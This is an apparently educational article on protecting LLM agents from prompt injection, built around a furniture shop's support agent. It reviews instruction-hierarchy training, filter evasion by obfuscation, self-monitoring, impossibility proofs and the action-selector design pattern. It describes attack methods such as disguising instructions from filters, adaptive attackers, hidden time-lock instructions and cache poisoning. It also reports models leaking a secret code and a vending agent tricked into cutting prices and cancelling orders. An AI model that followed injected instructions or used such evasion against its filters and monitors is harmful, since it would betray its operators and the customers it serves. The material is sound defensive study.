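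The second row can be read in two ways. The trained model withstood 99.6% of attempts, but the attackers still reached their goal on more than one task in nine. If every attempt had the same independent chance of success `p`, the chance of at least one success in `n` attempts would be

`1 − (1 − p)^n`

With `p = 0.004` and `n = 52`, that comes to about 19%. The observed 11.7% is lower, presumably because some rules break repeatedly and others hardly ever. A shop with one of the weak rules would therefore face a higher risk than the average.

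An attacker may not have to revise her message, because chat models usually choose their tokens partly at random. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (2026) tested this by repeatedly resending harmful requests unchanged. The attacks succeeded 100% of the time when judged only by the absence of refusal phrases, and 50% of the time when another LLM judged the content of the answers. These requests were jailbreaks, but the same randomness affects a model's replies to a customer who keeps asking for a stranger's address.

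Attackers can also automate the work. Guo and colleagues reversed the reward in their training set and used reinforcement learning to train an attacker against the finished model. The attacker's success rate started low and rose during training. Adding the output monitor made it rise much more slowly. The monitor had seemed of little use against fixed attacks, so a developer who tested it only on a fixed benchmark might have removed it.

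### Where reasoning models fail

A model that breaks a higher-ranking rule may have overlooked it, ranked it wrongly or failed to act on it. In *Where Instruction Hierarchy Breaks*, Kariyappa and Suh (2026) of Nvidia used models' written reasoning to tell these failures apart. They inserted zero, four or eight harmless exchanges between the system's instruction and the user's conflicting one in existing test cases. For each failure, an LLM judge compared the model's reasoning with its response and identified the first mistake.

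Failures generally became more common as the conversation grew longer, but their causes differed. With no inserted exchanges, most of Qwen3.6-35B-A3B's failures on formatting rules happened because it resolved the conflict wrongly. In longer conversations, it increasingly failed to identify the system's instruction. When Claude Sonnet 4.6 failed on safety rules, it usually reasoned correctly but then gave a response that broke the rule.

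In one such case, the user asked for the system's instructions in another form. The model wrote in its reasoning that the response must not contain a secret access code, but then restated the instructions with the code included. More training in ranking instructions may not help much with a failure like this. Kariyappa and Suh treat the written reasoning only as evidence of where a failure occurred, because it may not match what the model computed.

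Kariyappa and Suh's repair relies on the model being better at noticing violations of a rule than at following it. In a small experiment, the system prompt told Gemma 4 31B to respond only in English, and the user asked for French. The model kept to English 61.7% of the time after one inserted exchange and never after eight. But when the researchers asked the same model directly whether the user's message conflicted with a higher-ranking instruction, it was almost always right, and it was nearly as reliable at spotting responses that had broken the rule.

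They turned this into two kinds of self-monitoring, neither of which requires more training. An input monitor runs the model a second time to look for a conflict while the main run prepares its answer. If it finds one, the application discards the answer, adds a warning to the conversation and starts again. An output monitor checks the finished draft against the higher-ranking instructions and has the model rewrite it if necessary.

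Against fixed attacks, the output monitor eliminated 81% to 99% of failures on formatting rules in Gemma 4 31B, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.3. Kariyappa and Suh then let an attacker model revise its message up to eight times per task. The input monitor reduced successful attacks by 56% for Gemma and 45% for GPT-5.3, and the output monitor reduced them by 49% and 30%, respectively. The reductions were smaller for Claude.

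The input monitor had flagged nearly all the attacks that still succeeded, but the model broke the rule despite the warning. An application that stopped at the warning instead of letting the model try again would have blocked most of these attacks, although attackers would then have tried to avoid triggering the monitor.

Stopping at the warning would also block some innocent customers. Claude Sonnet 4.6's input monitor raised false warnings on 12.2% of harmless formatting requests, and Gemma's did so on 0.2%. The monitors also slow the system down. In a test with Gemma, the input monitor increased median response time by 17% and the output monitor by 48%.

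### Stronger training since IH-Challenge

A gap in the training data may explain some of the remaining failures. *Improving Instruction Hierarchy by Learning from Goal-Goal Conflicts* (Chen, Kariyappa et al., 2026) divides a task into goals, which specify what to do, and constraints, which limit how to do it. In IH-Challenge, at least one side of every conflict is a constraint, so the model never has to choose between two goals.

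They built 9,544 examples of the missing kind. In one, the system message tells the model to wrap the user's message in tags, and the user's message tells it to swap upper and lower case in the system message. The correct response wraps the user's instruction in tags without carrying it out. These examples teach the model to treat a lower-ranking message as text to process, even when it is worded as a command.

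Chen and colleagues measured conflict resistance, a model's performance under conflict divided by its performance without conflict. The tests covered varied tasks, including access rules and tool use. Training on the new examples alone raised conflict resistance by an average of 34.3 percentage points for Qwen3.5-9B and 19.4 for Gemma 4 12B. Adding the examples to an existing training set raised it by 18.0 and 10.5 points, respectively. They didn't test whether these gains survive an adaptive attack.

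Guo and colleagues kept either the attacker or the defender fixed, and ended by asking what would happen if both trained at once. OpenAI has since trained an attacker model, GPT-Red, alongside defenders (*GPT-Red*, 2026). GPT-Red earns a reward when an attack succeeds, and the defenders earn one when they resist and complete their original task. In *GPT-Red*, Wallace (2026) calls this the largest documented safety training run for an LLM.

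GPT-Red broke nearly every model up to GPT-5.5. It also attacked an AI agent that ran a vending machine in OpenAI's office. After practising on a simulation, it got the live agent to cut the price of an expensive item to $0.50, order a new item worth over $100 to sell at that price, and cancel another customer's order. The furniture shop's agent could face similar requests.

OpenAI then used GPT-Red's attacks to train GPT-5.6. The resulting model, GPT-5.6 Sol, failed on only 0.05% of GPT-Red's direct injections. One class of direct attack, which had worked more than 95% of the time on GPT-5.1, now worked less than 10% of the time. That is a large improvement, but a model with a very low average failure rate can still be much weaker against one kind of attack.

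OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports a further gain, to 99.99% robustness on tests of direct injection. Such figures depend on the attacks used, as results for indirect injection show. In OpenAI's own tests, Astra resisted 99.79% of indirect attacks per query, so 15 independent attempts would succeed at least once about 3% of the time. On a different set of indirect attacks, from the security company Gray Swan, the estimated success rate within 15 attempts was 8.5%.

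Even if the 99.99% figure held for every customer of the furniture shop, 1,000 independent attempts would have nearly a 10% chance of at least one success. Training lowers that chance but doesn't guarantee that the model will resist any particular message, and the shop can't predict which ones will succeed.

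## Why disguised attacks get past filters

Many developers put a filter in front of the agent rather than rely on its training alone. A filter is a separate program or model that labels a text as safe or unsafe, so the application can block unsafe messages before the agent reads them. Some filters also check the agent's replies. Attackers respond with obfuscation, which means changing the form of an unsafe text so that the filter labels it as safe but the agent's model still interprets it correctly.

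### What the filters read

The simplest filters use keyword rules, which flag a message if it matches a pattern such as "ignore" shortly before "instructions". Munirathinam (2026), in *Beyond Pattern Matching*, tested the rules of an open-source filter, prompt-shield, on 8,276 attacks that weren't used to design it. The rules caught about 92% of attacks that openly overrode instructions, but only 35% to 45% of subtle indirect injections without the usual keywords. Some filters also compare each message with a store of past attacks, which doesn't help against an attack unlike any of them.

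A trained classifier is a neural network that has learned from examples labelled as attacks or harmless. It reads a text and returns a score, and the developer picks the threshold for treating the text as an attack. Meta's Llama Prompt Guard 2, for example, comes in a version with 86 million parameters, while the models behind agents usually have billions. In *RAISED* (2026), the application ran this classifier on every tool result. If the safety score was below 0.5, the application replaced the whole result with a notice that it had omitted the data.

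A topic classifier doesn't look for attacks at all. It reads the message and decides whether it concerns the application's subject, such as furniture.

A language model can also act as a judge. It reads the message together with a description of what to look for and writes a verdict, sometimes with reasons. Ant Group's *SingGuard-NSFA* (2026) can work as a judge, which writes an analysis and lists the types of risk in 3.6 to 7.2 seconds per message, or as a classifier, which returns a score for each type of risk in about 50 milliseconds. A judge can recognise more disguises than a keyword list can, but it is an LLM reading the attacker's text, so the attacker can also aim instructions at it.

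### One text, two readers

To get past a filter, an attacker needs text that the filter classifies as harmless but the agent's model treats as an instruction. Such text is likely to exist wherever the filter and the model process input differently, and they usually differ in several ways.

One difference is training data. A classifier learns whatever separates the attacks in its training set from the harmless texts, and this may not be the writer's intent. Li, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Defenses Against Prompt Attacks Learn Surface Heuristics*, write the problem as

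`I(φ(x); z) ≫ I(intent(x); z)`

where `z` is the label, `φ(x)` is a surface feature of the text `x`, such as a particular word, and `I` measures how much one thing reveals about another. If the surface feature predicts the label much better than the intent does, training can succeed by relying on the feature.

They tested this mainly on chat models that developers had fine-tuned to reject injections. When they put two harmless general-knowledge questions in one prompt, one version of Llama 3 refused the first 6% of the time and the second 90%. Before the fine-tuning, it refused the second only 4% of the time. This is probably because attacks in the training data tended to come late in the prompt. Adding a single word that is common in attacks raised false refusals by up to 50%. A filter that has learned such cues will presumably also miss attacks that lack them.

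The filter and the agent's model can also tokenize text differently. An odd spelling may split a familiar word into pieces that mean little to a small classifier, while a larger model has been trained on enough misspellings to recover the word. Prompt Guard 2 officially supports eight languages, but many agents use models that can process far more. Filters also often check only one message, while the agent processes the whole conversation.

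Obfuscation changes what Damianakis and Psounis call "legibility to inspection". The request stays the same, but it becomes harder for a filter to recognise. A harmless question, "Where is my sofa?", can illustrate the main classes of disguise.

| Disguise | Harmless illustration | What the filter may lack |
|---|---|---|
| Altered characters | "Wh3re is my s0fa?" | Experience with the spelling |
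| Encoding | The question in Morse code | The ability to decode it |
| Another language | "Où est mon canapé ?" | Training in that language |
| Rewording | "I'm still sitting on the floor. Any news?" | The expected keywords |
| Splitting across messages | One message mentions a sofa, and the next asks where it is | The earlier message |

Rewording may be the hardest of these disguises to detect, because the text looks like ordinary writing. Splitting a harmful request across several messages defeats any filter that judges each message alone, however well the filter understands language. *On the Inseparability of Instructions and Data in Shared-Embedding Sequence Models* (2026) cites attacks of this kind that succeeded 90% to 99% of the time on open-weight models.

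A topic classifier can fail even when an off-topic request isn't disguised. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues describe a furniture retailer's chatbot whose classifier must give one verdict on each message. A customer might ask for the width of a sofa and, in the same message, for a limerick about the shop's main competitor. The classifier either lets both requests through or blocks both, including the legitimate question about the sofa. The shop could first split messages into separate requests, but that would probably require another model, which could also make mistakes.

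### Normalization, training and output checks

Defenders can normalize a message before filtering it, for instance by replacing lookalike characters with ordinary ones and decoding common encodings. This works only for changes the developer foresaw, and it doesn't catch rewording. It can also corrupt legitimate text, such as a product code that mixes letters and digits. If only the filter receives the normalized text, the filter and the agent still process different texts.

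Another option is to train the filter on disguised examples. In *HiveTraceGuard-Pro*, Oblakov, Sadiekh and Kokuykin (2026) trained a small filter this way for Russian and English. Their main test started from 450 harmless and 345 harmful Russian requests on matching topics. For example, a request promoting fascism had a harmless counterpart about the history of fascism. They then altered both kinds of request in eight ways, including random capitals, informal rewording and typing with the wrong keyboard layout.

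On unaltered requests, the filter wrongly flagged 5.3% of the harmless ones and missed 4.1% of the harmful ones. On altered requests, those rates rose to 13.9% and 12.3%. Informal rewording, which the filter had not been trained on, caused the most misses (30.7%), and the wrong keyboard layout caused the most false alarms (26.2%). Those false alarms affect innocent people, since anyone who switches between Russian and English can forget to change the layout.

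An earlier version of the filter missed 67.5% of harmful requests typed in the wrong keyboard layout, even though it had trained on that kind of disguise. The training data replaced a handful of letters differently from the test data. After Oblakov and colleagues made the replacements match and rebalanced the training examples, the filter missed 12.5%. Because they changed several things at once, the matching may not explain the whole improvement, but the earlier version had clearly not learned to handle the disguise in general.

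They also tried six rounds of additional training data and one change to the training objective. When the filter caught more disguised harmful requests, it tended to flag more disguised harmless ones too, and when it flagged fewer harmless ones, it tended to miss more harmful ones. They kept the filter the same size throughout, so a larger one might do better.

A third defence is to check the agent's output. If the answer is in plain language, an output filter can check it without decoding the request, and the output monitor in IH-Challenge slowed down an automated attacker. But an attacker can also ask for the answer in disguised form, and checking the final reply is too late if a tool has already opened the return.

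Output filters also make mistakes. On a small test set that Oblakov and colleagues held back until their filter was final, it caught 142 of the 156 attacks, including all 22 labelled as prompt injections. When they gave it the replies to those attacks, it missed 19 of the 85 harmful ones and flagged 40 of the 71 safe ones. Of those 40, 22 were refusals, so the filter would have blocked an agent that had done the right thing. The filter received each reply without the request, and the safe replies were unusual because they continued the role-play of a jailbreak attempt. On an earlier test set, it had flagged only 4.3% of safe replies.

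### How recent filters compare

The SingGuard-NSFA paper compares its filter with ten others on 63,431 messages in 133 languages, of which 29,474 were risky. Seven language models voted on the labels. The false-alarm rates below are calculated from the paper's reported precision and recall.

| Filter | Risky messages caught | Harmless messages flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Llama Prompt Guard 2 | 11.9% | 2.2% |
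| Qwen3Guard-Gen | 47.7% | 0.5% |
| DeBERTa-PI-v2 | 52.6% | 40.1% |
| AgentDoG1.5-FG | 90.1% | 19.6% |
| SingGuard-NSFA, largest version, as judge | 98.6% | 4.2% |

The comparison favours SingGuard-NSFA because its training data came from much the same process as the test. The test's risky messages also included requests for malware and wasteful computation, which a filter built only for injections isn't meant to catch. On 3,435 messages adapted from five public collections, SingGuard-NSFA still caught 97.6% of the risky ones, but it flagged about a third of the harmless ones. The harmless messages also came from security tests, so many probably looked suspicious.

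Oblakov and colleagues ran 35 filters, including their own, on a broader mix of safety tests. The median filter flagged 22.7% of harmless texts and missed 22.2% of harmful ones. One detector built for injections flagged every harmless text, and another missed 98.9% of the harmful ones.

These comparisons all used fixed sets of attacks. Wang and colleagues found that 14 of the 37 attack papers they reviewed used automated search to find effective wording, while tests of defences still relied mainly on handwritten templates. *The Attacker Moves Second* reported in 2025 that adaptive attacks, which are designed with knowledge of the defence, beat most of twelve published defences. Munirathinam saw the same effect in a small test of a detector for reworded attacks. The detector caught 19 of 20 attacks at first, but none after the attacker took its table of known synonyms into account.

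### What a 1% error rate means

Even a filter far better than the median can produce mostly false alarms, because most messages are harmless. Suppose the furniture shop receives 1,000,000 messages, of which 1,000 are attacks, and its filter catches 99% of attacks and wrongly flags 1% of harmless messages. The filter then flags 990 attacks and 9,990 harmless messages.

1. It catches 990 attacks and misses 10.
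2. It flags 1% of the 999,000 harmless messages, which makes 9,990 false alarms.
3. It raises 10,980 alerts in total, and 990 of them, or about 9%, are real.

In general, if a share `q` of messages are attacks, and the filter flags a share `r` of attacks and a share `f` of harmless messages, the share of alerts that are real is

`rq / (rq + f(1 − q))`

When attacks are rare, the false-alarm rate `f` matters most. Cutting it from 1% to 0.1% would make about half of the alerts real. But a developer usually reduces false alarms by raising the alert threshold, which makes the filter miss more attacks.

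If the shop blocks every flagged message, it turns away nearly 10,000 harmless ones to stop 990 attacks. If its staff review the alerts instead, they read about eleven for each attack they find.

The 10 missed attacks may also understate the risk from one persistent attacker, because the chance that at least one attack succeeds grows with repeated tries, as it does against a trained model. If each try has an independent 1% chance of passing the filter, the chance that at least one of 100 tries passes is about 63%.

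Real tries aren't independent. A keyword rule always gives the same result on the same text, so resending a blocked message achieves nothing, but an attacker who learns from each refusal may need far fewer than 100 tries. Even after a message passes the filter, the attack works only if the agent's model follows the message's instructions.

### What the impossibility arguments prove

Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues (2023) argue in *LLM Censorship* that no filter can reliably judge every text by its meaning. By Rice's theorem, a result in computability theory, no algorithm can decide for every program whether the program's behaviour has a given property, unless all programs have it or none do. Messages to an LLM can contain programs, so no filter can reliably judge every message by what its program would do. Strictly, the theorem covers only idealised computers with unlimited memory, as Glukhov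 and colleagues acknowledge.

Their next argument concerns output filters and also holds for texts of limited length. They assume that the model can apply any reversible transformation the user describes, such as a cipher, and that a forbidden text is still forbidden after a transformation the user can reverse. They also assume that the filter has no information about which transformations the user knows.

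1. Suppose the filter permits some texts and forbids others.
2. Take equally many texts of each kind and pair them off. The pairing is itself a reversible transformation, `g`.
3. In place of a forbidden text `y`, the model can output its permitted partner, `g(y)`.
4. A user who knows the pairing can recover `y`, so `g(y)` should have been forbidden too, which contradicts the first step.

The filter must therefore permit everything or nothing. In practice, models make mistakes with complicated transformations, and attackers rarely know in advance which texts a filter permits.

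Glukhov and colleagues also point out that harmless answers can together reveal forbidden information. If the shop's agent must not reveal the date of an unannounced sale, a customer could ask in separate conversations when extra staff start and when the shop closes to change its price labels. A filter that checks one conversation at a time would find nothing to block. The customer does have to know which questions to ask and how the answers fit together.

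They allow one exception, a system restricted to inputs and outputs that someone has approved in advance, much like an allowlist of requests. This restriction makes the LLM considerably less useful. They conclude that developers should treat the problem as one of computer security, with measures such as access controls.

The argument about transformations seems to matter more for an agent's replies than for its tool calls. A customer can decode a disguised reply, but the shop's code runs only calls in the required format, so a disguised call to the returns tool would do nothing.

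Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025), in *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment*, studied filters that run much faster than the model they protect. Their proof uses time-lock puzzles, which are quick to set but slow to solve. One such puzzle is to compute

`r^(2^t) mod n`

where `n` is the product of two secret prime numbers. Someone who knows the primes can take a shortcut. Anyone else has to square `r`, square the result, and so on, `t` times in a row, and more computers don't speed this up.

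In the proof, the attacker encrypts an instruction with a key derived from the puzzle's solution and hides the result in the word choices of an innocent-looking message. The model has enough time to solve the puzzle, recover the instruction and follow it, but the filter doesn't, so it can't tell this message from an innocent one.

The proof assumes that such puzzles are as hard as cryptographers believe and that there are many possible innocent messages. It also needs a model built specifically to recover the hidden instructions, which Ball and colleagues admit is contrived. They have therefore shown that there are LLMs that no fast prompt filter can protect, but not that the furniture shop's model is one of them. They argue that the result is still relevant because some weaknesses in cryptography that once looked artificial later led to real attacks. They also ask who would make sure that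 the filter behaves if it were as powerful as the model.

They prove a similar result for output filters, which holds even if the filter has more computing power than the model. The difficulty here is that nobody can tell from the output whether it is harmful. That may be true of a complex business plan, but the shop can look up whether an order belongs to the customer.

A later proof, *The Defense Trilemma* (2026), covers defences that rewrite unsafe prompts and leave safe ones unchanged. It assumes that a small change in the prompt produces only a small change in the rewritten version. It doesn't apply to blocklists or to classifiers that only reject messages, which make up most of the filters described here.

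### What filters are still good for

Despite these proofs, an ordinary filter can still be useful against ordinary attackers. Many people will paste in an attack they found online, and a simple filter can stop many of these attacks. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues note that a filter also makes a skilled attacker's work harder, because the same text has to get past the filter and also work on the agent's model.

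Combining different filters can help further. In one of Munirathinam's tests, an adaptive attack cut one detector's detection rate from 100% to zero, but the full set of detectors still caught all 20 attacks. The attacker had adapted to only that detector, so the test doesn't show how well the full set would work against someone who had studied every detector.

Filters can also reveal persistent attackers. Prompt-shield tracks messages that come close to its threshold. In a test, after ten such messages from one source, it blocked a message it would normally have let through. The shop could likewise count alerts per account. One alert probably means little, given the share of false alarms, but thirty from the same customer in an hour would be worth investigating.

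Because most alerts may be false, the response to a single one should probably be mild, such as passing the conversation to a member of staff. Oblakov and colleagues use their filter's verdict to sort messages and leave blocking, refusing or rewriting to the application. The developer must also decide whether the application lets every message through unchecked or turns every customer away when the filter is down. Neither is acceptable if the filter is all that protects other people's orders.

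## The action-selector pattern

Training and filters can't guarantee that no customer's message will steer the model, so Beurer-Kellner and colleagues look for agent designs that would stay secure even if one did. The first and strictest of the six designs in their June 2025 paper is the action-selector pattern. The model only translates a request into one or more actions that the developer defined in advance, and it never sees the results of those actions. The researchers compare this to a switch statement, which runs whichever piece of code the programmer has assigned to a given value, with the language model supplying the value.

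All six designs follow the principle that once an agent has read untrusted input, it must be impossible for that input to trigger an action with negative side effects on the system or its surroundings. At the least, the agent must be unable to call tools that could break the system's integrity or confidentiality. Its output also shouldn't cause harm later, for instance through a link that sends private data to an attacker.

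The principle needs interpretation when the untrusted input is the customer's own message. A support agent acts almost entirely on such messages, so a strict reading would stop it from doing anything of consequence. The word "negative" allows a looser reading, under which the agent could accept the return of a customer's own sofa within the return period, since the shop doesn't mind that. Someone then has to decide, for each action, whether it would still be acceptable if a hostile customer triggered it.

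### One request, step by step

Suppose the furniture shop rebuilds its agent in this way. The code that handles a message could be as short as this:

```
handle(session, message):
    customer = session.customer_id
    choice = model(ACTION_LIST, message)
    if choice not in ACTIONS:
        return NO_MATCH_TEMPLATE
    result = ACTIONS[choice](customer)
    return fill(TEMPLATES[choice], result)
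```

A customer asks when her sofa will arrive.

1. Her message arrives with her login session. The code takes her identity from the session, so nothing she types can change it.
2. The model receives the message and a list of actions, each with a name and a one-line description. It receives no order data.
3. The model returns `show_order_status`. If no action fitted, it should return "none".
4. The code looks up the name in its own table. If the model has returned "none", an invented name or a paragraph of prose, the lookup fails and the customer gets a fixed message about what the agent can do.
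5. The code runs the function for that action with her identity, and the function fetches her open orders.
6. The code puts the product and the date into a sentence that someone at the shop wrote beforehand, and sends it to her browser.

The original agent ran the model a second time, with the order data in its input, to write the reply. In the new design, the model's part ends at step 3, so it never receives data from the database or writes text that the customer reads. The check in step 4 is a plain string comparison, though a developer can also enforce the format while the model is generating its output.

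This code handles each message separately, so if the customer then asks "And the lamp?", the model lacks the context to interpret the question. The application could add her earlier messages to the input, since they come from the same person. It should leave out the filled-in templates, because they contain results. The furniture shop's results are product names and dates from its own database, but in an application that displays reviews or emails, the results could contain a stranger's instructions.

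### What the pattern guarantees

Let `A` be the set of actions and `M(x)` the choice that remains after the name check when the message is `x`. Then, for every `x`,

`M(x) ∈ A ∪ {none}`

Let `h(a, u)` be the harm that action `a` does when user `u` triggers it, and suppose that "none" does no harm. It follows that

`h(M(x), u) ≤ max h(a, u)`, taken over all `a` in `A`

The worst any message can do is therefore trigger the worst action on that user's list. This limit doesn't depend on the message's wording, and it would hold even if every injection succeeded. In a post on the paper by Beurer-Kellner and colleagues, Willison recommends a similar assumption, that anyone who gets hostile tokens into a model's input has complete control over its output, including its tool calls.

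A developer can apply the bound by imagining the model replaced by a web page with one button for each action. If the shop would let every logged-in customer press those buttons in any order and as often as they like, an injection gains the customer nothing. If it wouldn't, the shop is relying on the model to stop some customers from pressing some buttons, which the model may fail to do.

### How far the immunity goes

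Beurer-Kellner and colleagues write that the pattern makes agents "immune to prompt injections". This seems right for indirect injection. In one of their case studies, an assistant finds and moves files on a user's computer, and an attacker controls the names and contents of some of those files. Under the pattern, the model turns the user's request into predefined commands and never looks at the files, so instructions hidden in them cannot reach it.

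The paper claims less about hostile users. It says that the pattern "can also be effective" against them if the application removes the user's prompt before the agent replies. In the case study of a furniture retailer's chatbot, where the customer is the main threat, the security argument is that all the requests on the list are "presumably" safe to execute. Much of the argument depends on that assumption, so whether an agent is immune to its own users depends on its particular list. Two shops could follow the pattern equally faithfully, and one agent could be immune while the other is not.

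Suppose the shop adds an action called `give_voucher`, and the description tells the model to choose it only for customers whose delivery is more than two weeks late. The model can still only choose actions on the list, but the worst of them is now giving a voucher, and anyone who convinces the model that her sofa is that late can get one. Similarly, a fixed list of actions would have done little to protect OpenAI's vending-machine agent from GPT-Red if "change a price" had been on it. The voucher would be safe if code checked the delivery date before issuing it.

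An action that is safe against hostile customers can still put customers themselves at risk. The shop loses nothing by letting a customer cancel her latest order with a message, since she is already allowed to cancel it. But an attacker could trick her into pasting a malicious prompt that cancels an order she wanted to keep. For each action, the shop has to consider whether a customer could harm the shop by triggering it on purpose, or harm herself by triggering it by accident.

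### Twelve actions for the furniture shop

Twelve narrower actions could replace the original agent's four tools.

| Action | What the code does |
|---|---|
| `show_order_status` | Shows the customer's open orders and their delivery dates |
| `list_past_orders` | Lists her earlier purchases |
| `open_delivery_page` | Links to the page for changing a delivery date |
| `open_returns_page` | Links to the returns form |
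| `open_cancellation_page` | Links to the cancellation form |
| `open_account_settings` | Links to her password and payment settings |
| `show_returns_policy` | Shows a fixed text |
| `show_delivery_charges` | Shows a fixed text |
| `show_opening_hours` | Shows a fixed text |
| `show_promotions` | Shows the offers open to everyone |
| `email_invoice` | Sends her latest invoice to the address on her account |
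| `contact_staff` | Puts her in the queue for a member of staff |

None of these actions takes an argument. The old lookup tool needed an order number, so a customer could enter her neighbour's. The new one needs no number because it shows all of the customer's own open orders.

Four of the actions only link to pages that the website already has. The example customer service chatbot in Beurer-Kellner and colleagues' paper works in much the same way. It can retrieve a link to the customer's last order or refer her to the settings panel for her password or payment details. The linked page works as it did before, including any check of who is logged in. If the returns form has a security flaw, a customer could already exploit it without the agent.

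The last two actions on this list are the worst because they have side effects. One sends an email and the other takes up an employee's time. A single use is harmless, but a customer who triggered either one a thousand times would be a nuisance, so the shop should limit how often each account can use them.

Customers often want two things at once, such as a delivery date and the returns policy, so the shop might let the model choose up to three actions per message. The number of possible ordered sequences is

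`12 + 12² + 12³ = 12 + 144 + 1,728 = 1,884`

A program can run every one of these sequences against a copy of the database. Of these, 1,110 use only the ten actions without side effects, and in those the order of the actions affects only the layout of the reply. The other 774 include at least one email or one request for staff. Raising the limits to twenty actions and five per message would give 3,368,420 sequences.

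Actions that are safe alone can be unsafe together, so sequences of actions are worth reviewing too. If the shop replaced two of its links with actions that directly cancel an order and open a return, and each action issued a refund, a customer who triggered both in one message might be refunded twice for one sofa.

The limit of three actions applies to a single message, and the same customer can send another a minute later, so checking the 1,884 sequences doesn't cover everything she could do in an evening. To cover it, the shop needs an invariant, which is a condition that holds at the start and that no action can break. One such condition is that the shop never refunds an item more than once. If each of the twelve actions preserves this condition, so does every sequence of them, however long.

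The small number of outcomes also makes it hard to get secrets out of the model. A message can have 1,885 outcomes, including "none", so each outcome carries less than 11 bits of information. A computer usually uses 8 bits to store a single letter. A patient attacker might still reconstruct parts of the model's instructions from its choices, so passwords don't belong in the instructions in this design either.

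### One override in both designs

Suppose a logged-in customer wants to see her neighbour's order. She writes a message that completely overrides the model's instructions, and it works equally well on the models in both designs in the table.

| Stage | Four tools in a loop | Twelve actions |
|---|---|---|
| Model's output | `look_up_order` with the neighbour's number | `show_order_status` |
| Check by the code | The call has the right format | The name is on the list |
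| Result from the database | The neighbour's name, address and purchases | The attacker's own open orders |
| Model's next input | The neighbour's details | None |
| What the attacker sees | The neighbour's details, in the model's words | Her own orders, in the shop's template |

In the old design, the attacker could then postpone the neighbour's delivery with another correctly formatted call. In the new design, no function accepts an order number, so the model can't pass on the neighbour's. If the model responds to the override by inventing a thirteenth action, the lookup fails.

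The customer can't get a written promise of a discount either, though the old agent could give her one. The new model may well generate the same promise, but the code would discard the text because it doesn't match the name of any action. At most, she can trigger `show_promotions`, which shows her the same promotions everybody else sees.

An override in a customer's message can still make the model choose the wrong action, such as showing the opening hours when she asked for her order, but this inconveniences only the customer who wrote the message.

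### Choosing by name

An action can be chosen in several ways, which fail differently. In the design above, a language model reads the action descriptions and returns a name. It typically fails by misunderstanding the request, which may fit two actions or none, or because the descriptions overlap.

*Task-Oriented Dialogue with In-Context Learning* (Bocklisch, Werkmeister and colleagues, 2024) describes a way of handling unclear requests. The researchers work at Rasa, which makes software for building chatbots, and their system predates the paper on design patterns by more than a year. Its model can return a "clarify" command that names several possible tasks. If a bank's customer types only "card", the system asks whether she wants to freeze, unfreeze or cancel her card. The furniture shop could do the same with a template and two buttons, and the model would still write nothing that the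 customer reads.

### Matching against a list of requests

For the furniture retailer, Beurer-Kellner and colleagues propose a variant in which no language model has to choose a name. The developers write an allowlist of requests that an honest customer might make. An embedding model turns each whole request into one list of numbers, arranged so that texts with similar meanings usually get similar lists. The agent does the same with the incoming message and compares the two by cosine similarity, which is 1 if the lists point in exactly the same direction. If

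`cos(E(x), E(k)) ≥ τ`

where `E` is the embedding model, `x` the message, `k` a request on the allowlist and `τ` a threshold, then the message counts as a match.

Whether this is secure depends on what happens after a match. If the agent runs the stored request, the customer's wording has no further influence, and the guarantee is the same as before. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues also discuss a booking assistant whose allowlist acts only as a filter, passing the customer's own message to an ordinary agent if it matches. They conclude that this agent is as vulnerable to messages about booking as it would be without the list.

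An agent that runs only stored requests will still sometimes run the wrong one, because embeddings capture a sentence's topic better than its exact meaning. *Enhancing Negation Awareness in Universal Text Embeddings* (Cao, 2025) compares the sentence "Polar bear DNA may help fight obesity" with a close paraphrase and with its negation. Eight of nine embedding models gave the negation a higher similarity score than the paraphrase, and the ninth scored them equally. One widely used model, bge-large, gave the paraphrase 0.89 and the negation 0.94.

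Cao found the same problem when repeating the comparison on a large collection of sentence pairs that people had rated for similarity. The negation was closer than the paraphrase for about 23% of the pairs rated most alike, averaged over the models, and for 52% of those rated roughly similar. *Learning Robust Negation Text Representations* (2025) likewise cites earlier findings that "I go to school" and "I do not go to school" have very similar embeddings. A customer's message saying that she does not want to cancel her order may therefore match the stored request for a cancellation.

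Adjusting the threshold can't fix this. With bge-large, any threshold low enough to accept the polar bear paraphrase also accepts the negation. Zhang, Yao and colleagues (2026) state the general rule in *Similarity Is Not Validity*: if a wrong match scores at least as high as a right one, every threshold that admits the right one also admits the wrong one. They studied semantic caches, which save money by reusing a stored answer when a new question has a similar embedding. These caches use the same matching rule as an allowlist, and their scores for correct and incorrect matches overlap.

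They also explain why a cleverer comparison of the embeddings wouldn't be enough. Let `X` be the original texts, `Z` their embeddings and `Y` the fact of whether the match is right. If the texts contain information about `Y` that the embeddings have lost, then

`I(Y; Z) < I(Y; X)`

where `I` again measures how much one thing reveals about another. No calculation that starts from `Z` alone can recover the difference. An extra condition in a request, for example, can change the right answer completely while hardly moving the embedding. Their remedy for caches goes back to the stored text and tests whether deleting part of it brings it closer to the new question, which suggests that someone added the deleted part for another purpose. At a setting that rejected 5% of valid matches, it blocked between 82.0% and 98.2% of malicious entries, depending on the type of attack.

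Attackers can also cause false matches deliberately. In *From Similarity to Vulnerability*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026) argue that this weakness is inherent in matching by similarity. Their attacks achieved hit rates of 78% to 88% on two commercial caches.

These attacks are much more serious for a shared cache, where an attacker can plant an answer that later users receive, than for the shop's allowlist. Customers can't add anything to the allowlist, so a forced match only gets the attacker a stored request that she could have made openly. False matches probably hurt honest customers most. If a customer who wants to keep her sofa is wrongly matched to "cancel my order", she can close the form if the match only opens one, but the mistake does real harm if it cancels the order immediately.

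### Templates with slots

The third variant lets the model fill in placeholders in a predefined action. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues give the example of a predefined SQL query. The shop could have an action `change_delivery(order, date)`, so that a customer can change a delivery date without opening a form.

The guarantee now covers every combination of an action and its values, so its strength depends on what the slots accept. If the order slot accepts only the customer's three open orders and the shop offers ten delivery dates, there are 30 possible calls, all for her own furniture. If the slot accepts any eight-digit number, the same ten dates give a billion possible calls, and some of them postpone the neighbour's delivery. A parameterised query doesn't prevent this, because the neighbour's order number is a valid value, so the shop's code has to check that the order belongs to the customer.

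Free-text slots weaken the guarantee most. If an action accepts a note for the delivery driver, the set of possible calls is practically unlimited, and the customer's words reach whoever reads the note. A driver will probably ignore strange instructions in it, but another language model that plans the routes might follow them, which would turn a direct injection into an indirect one.

### Implementations and tests

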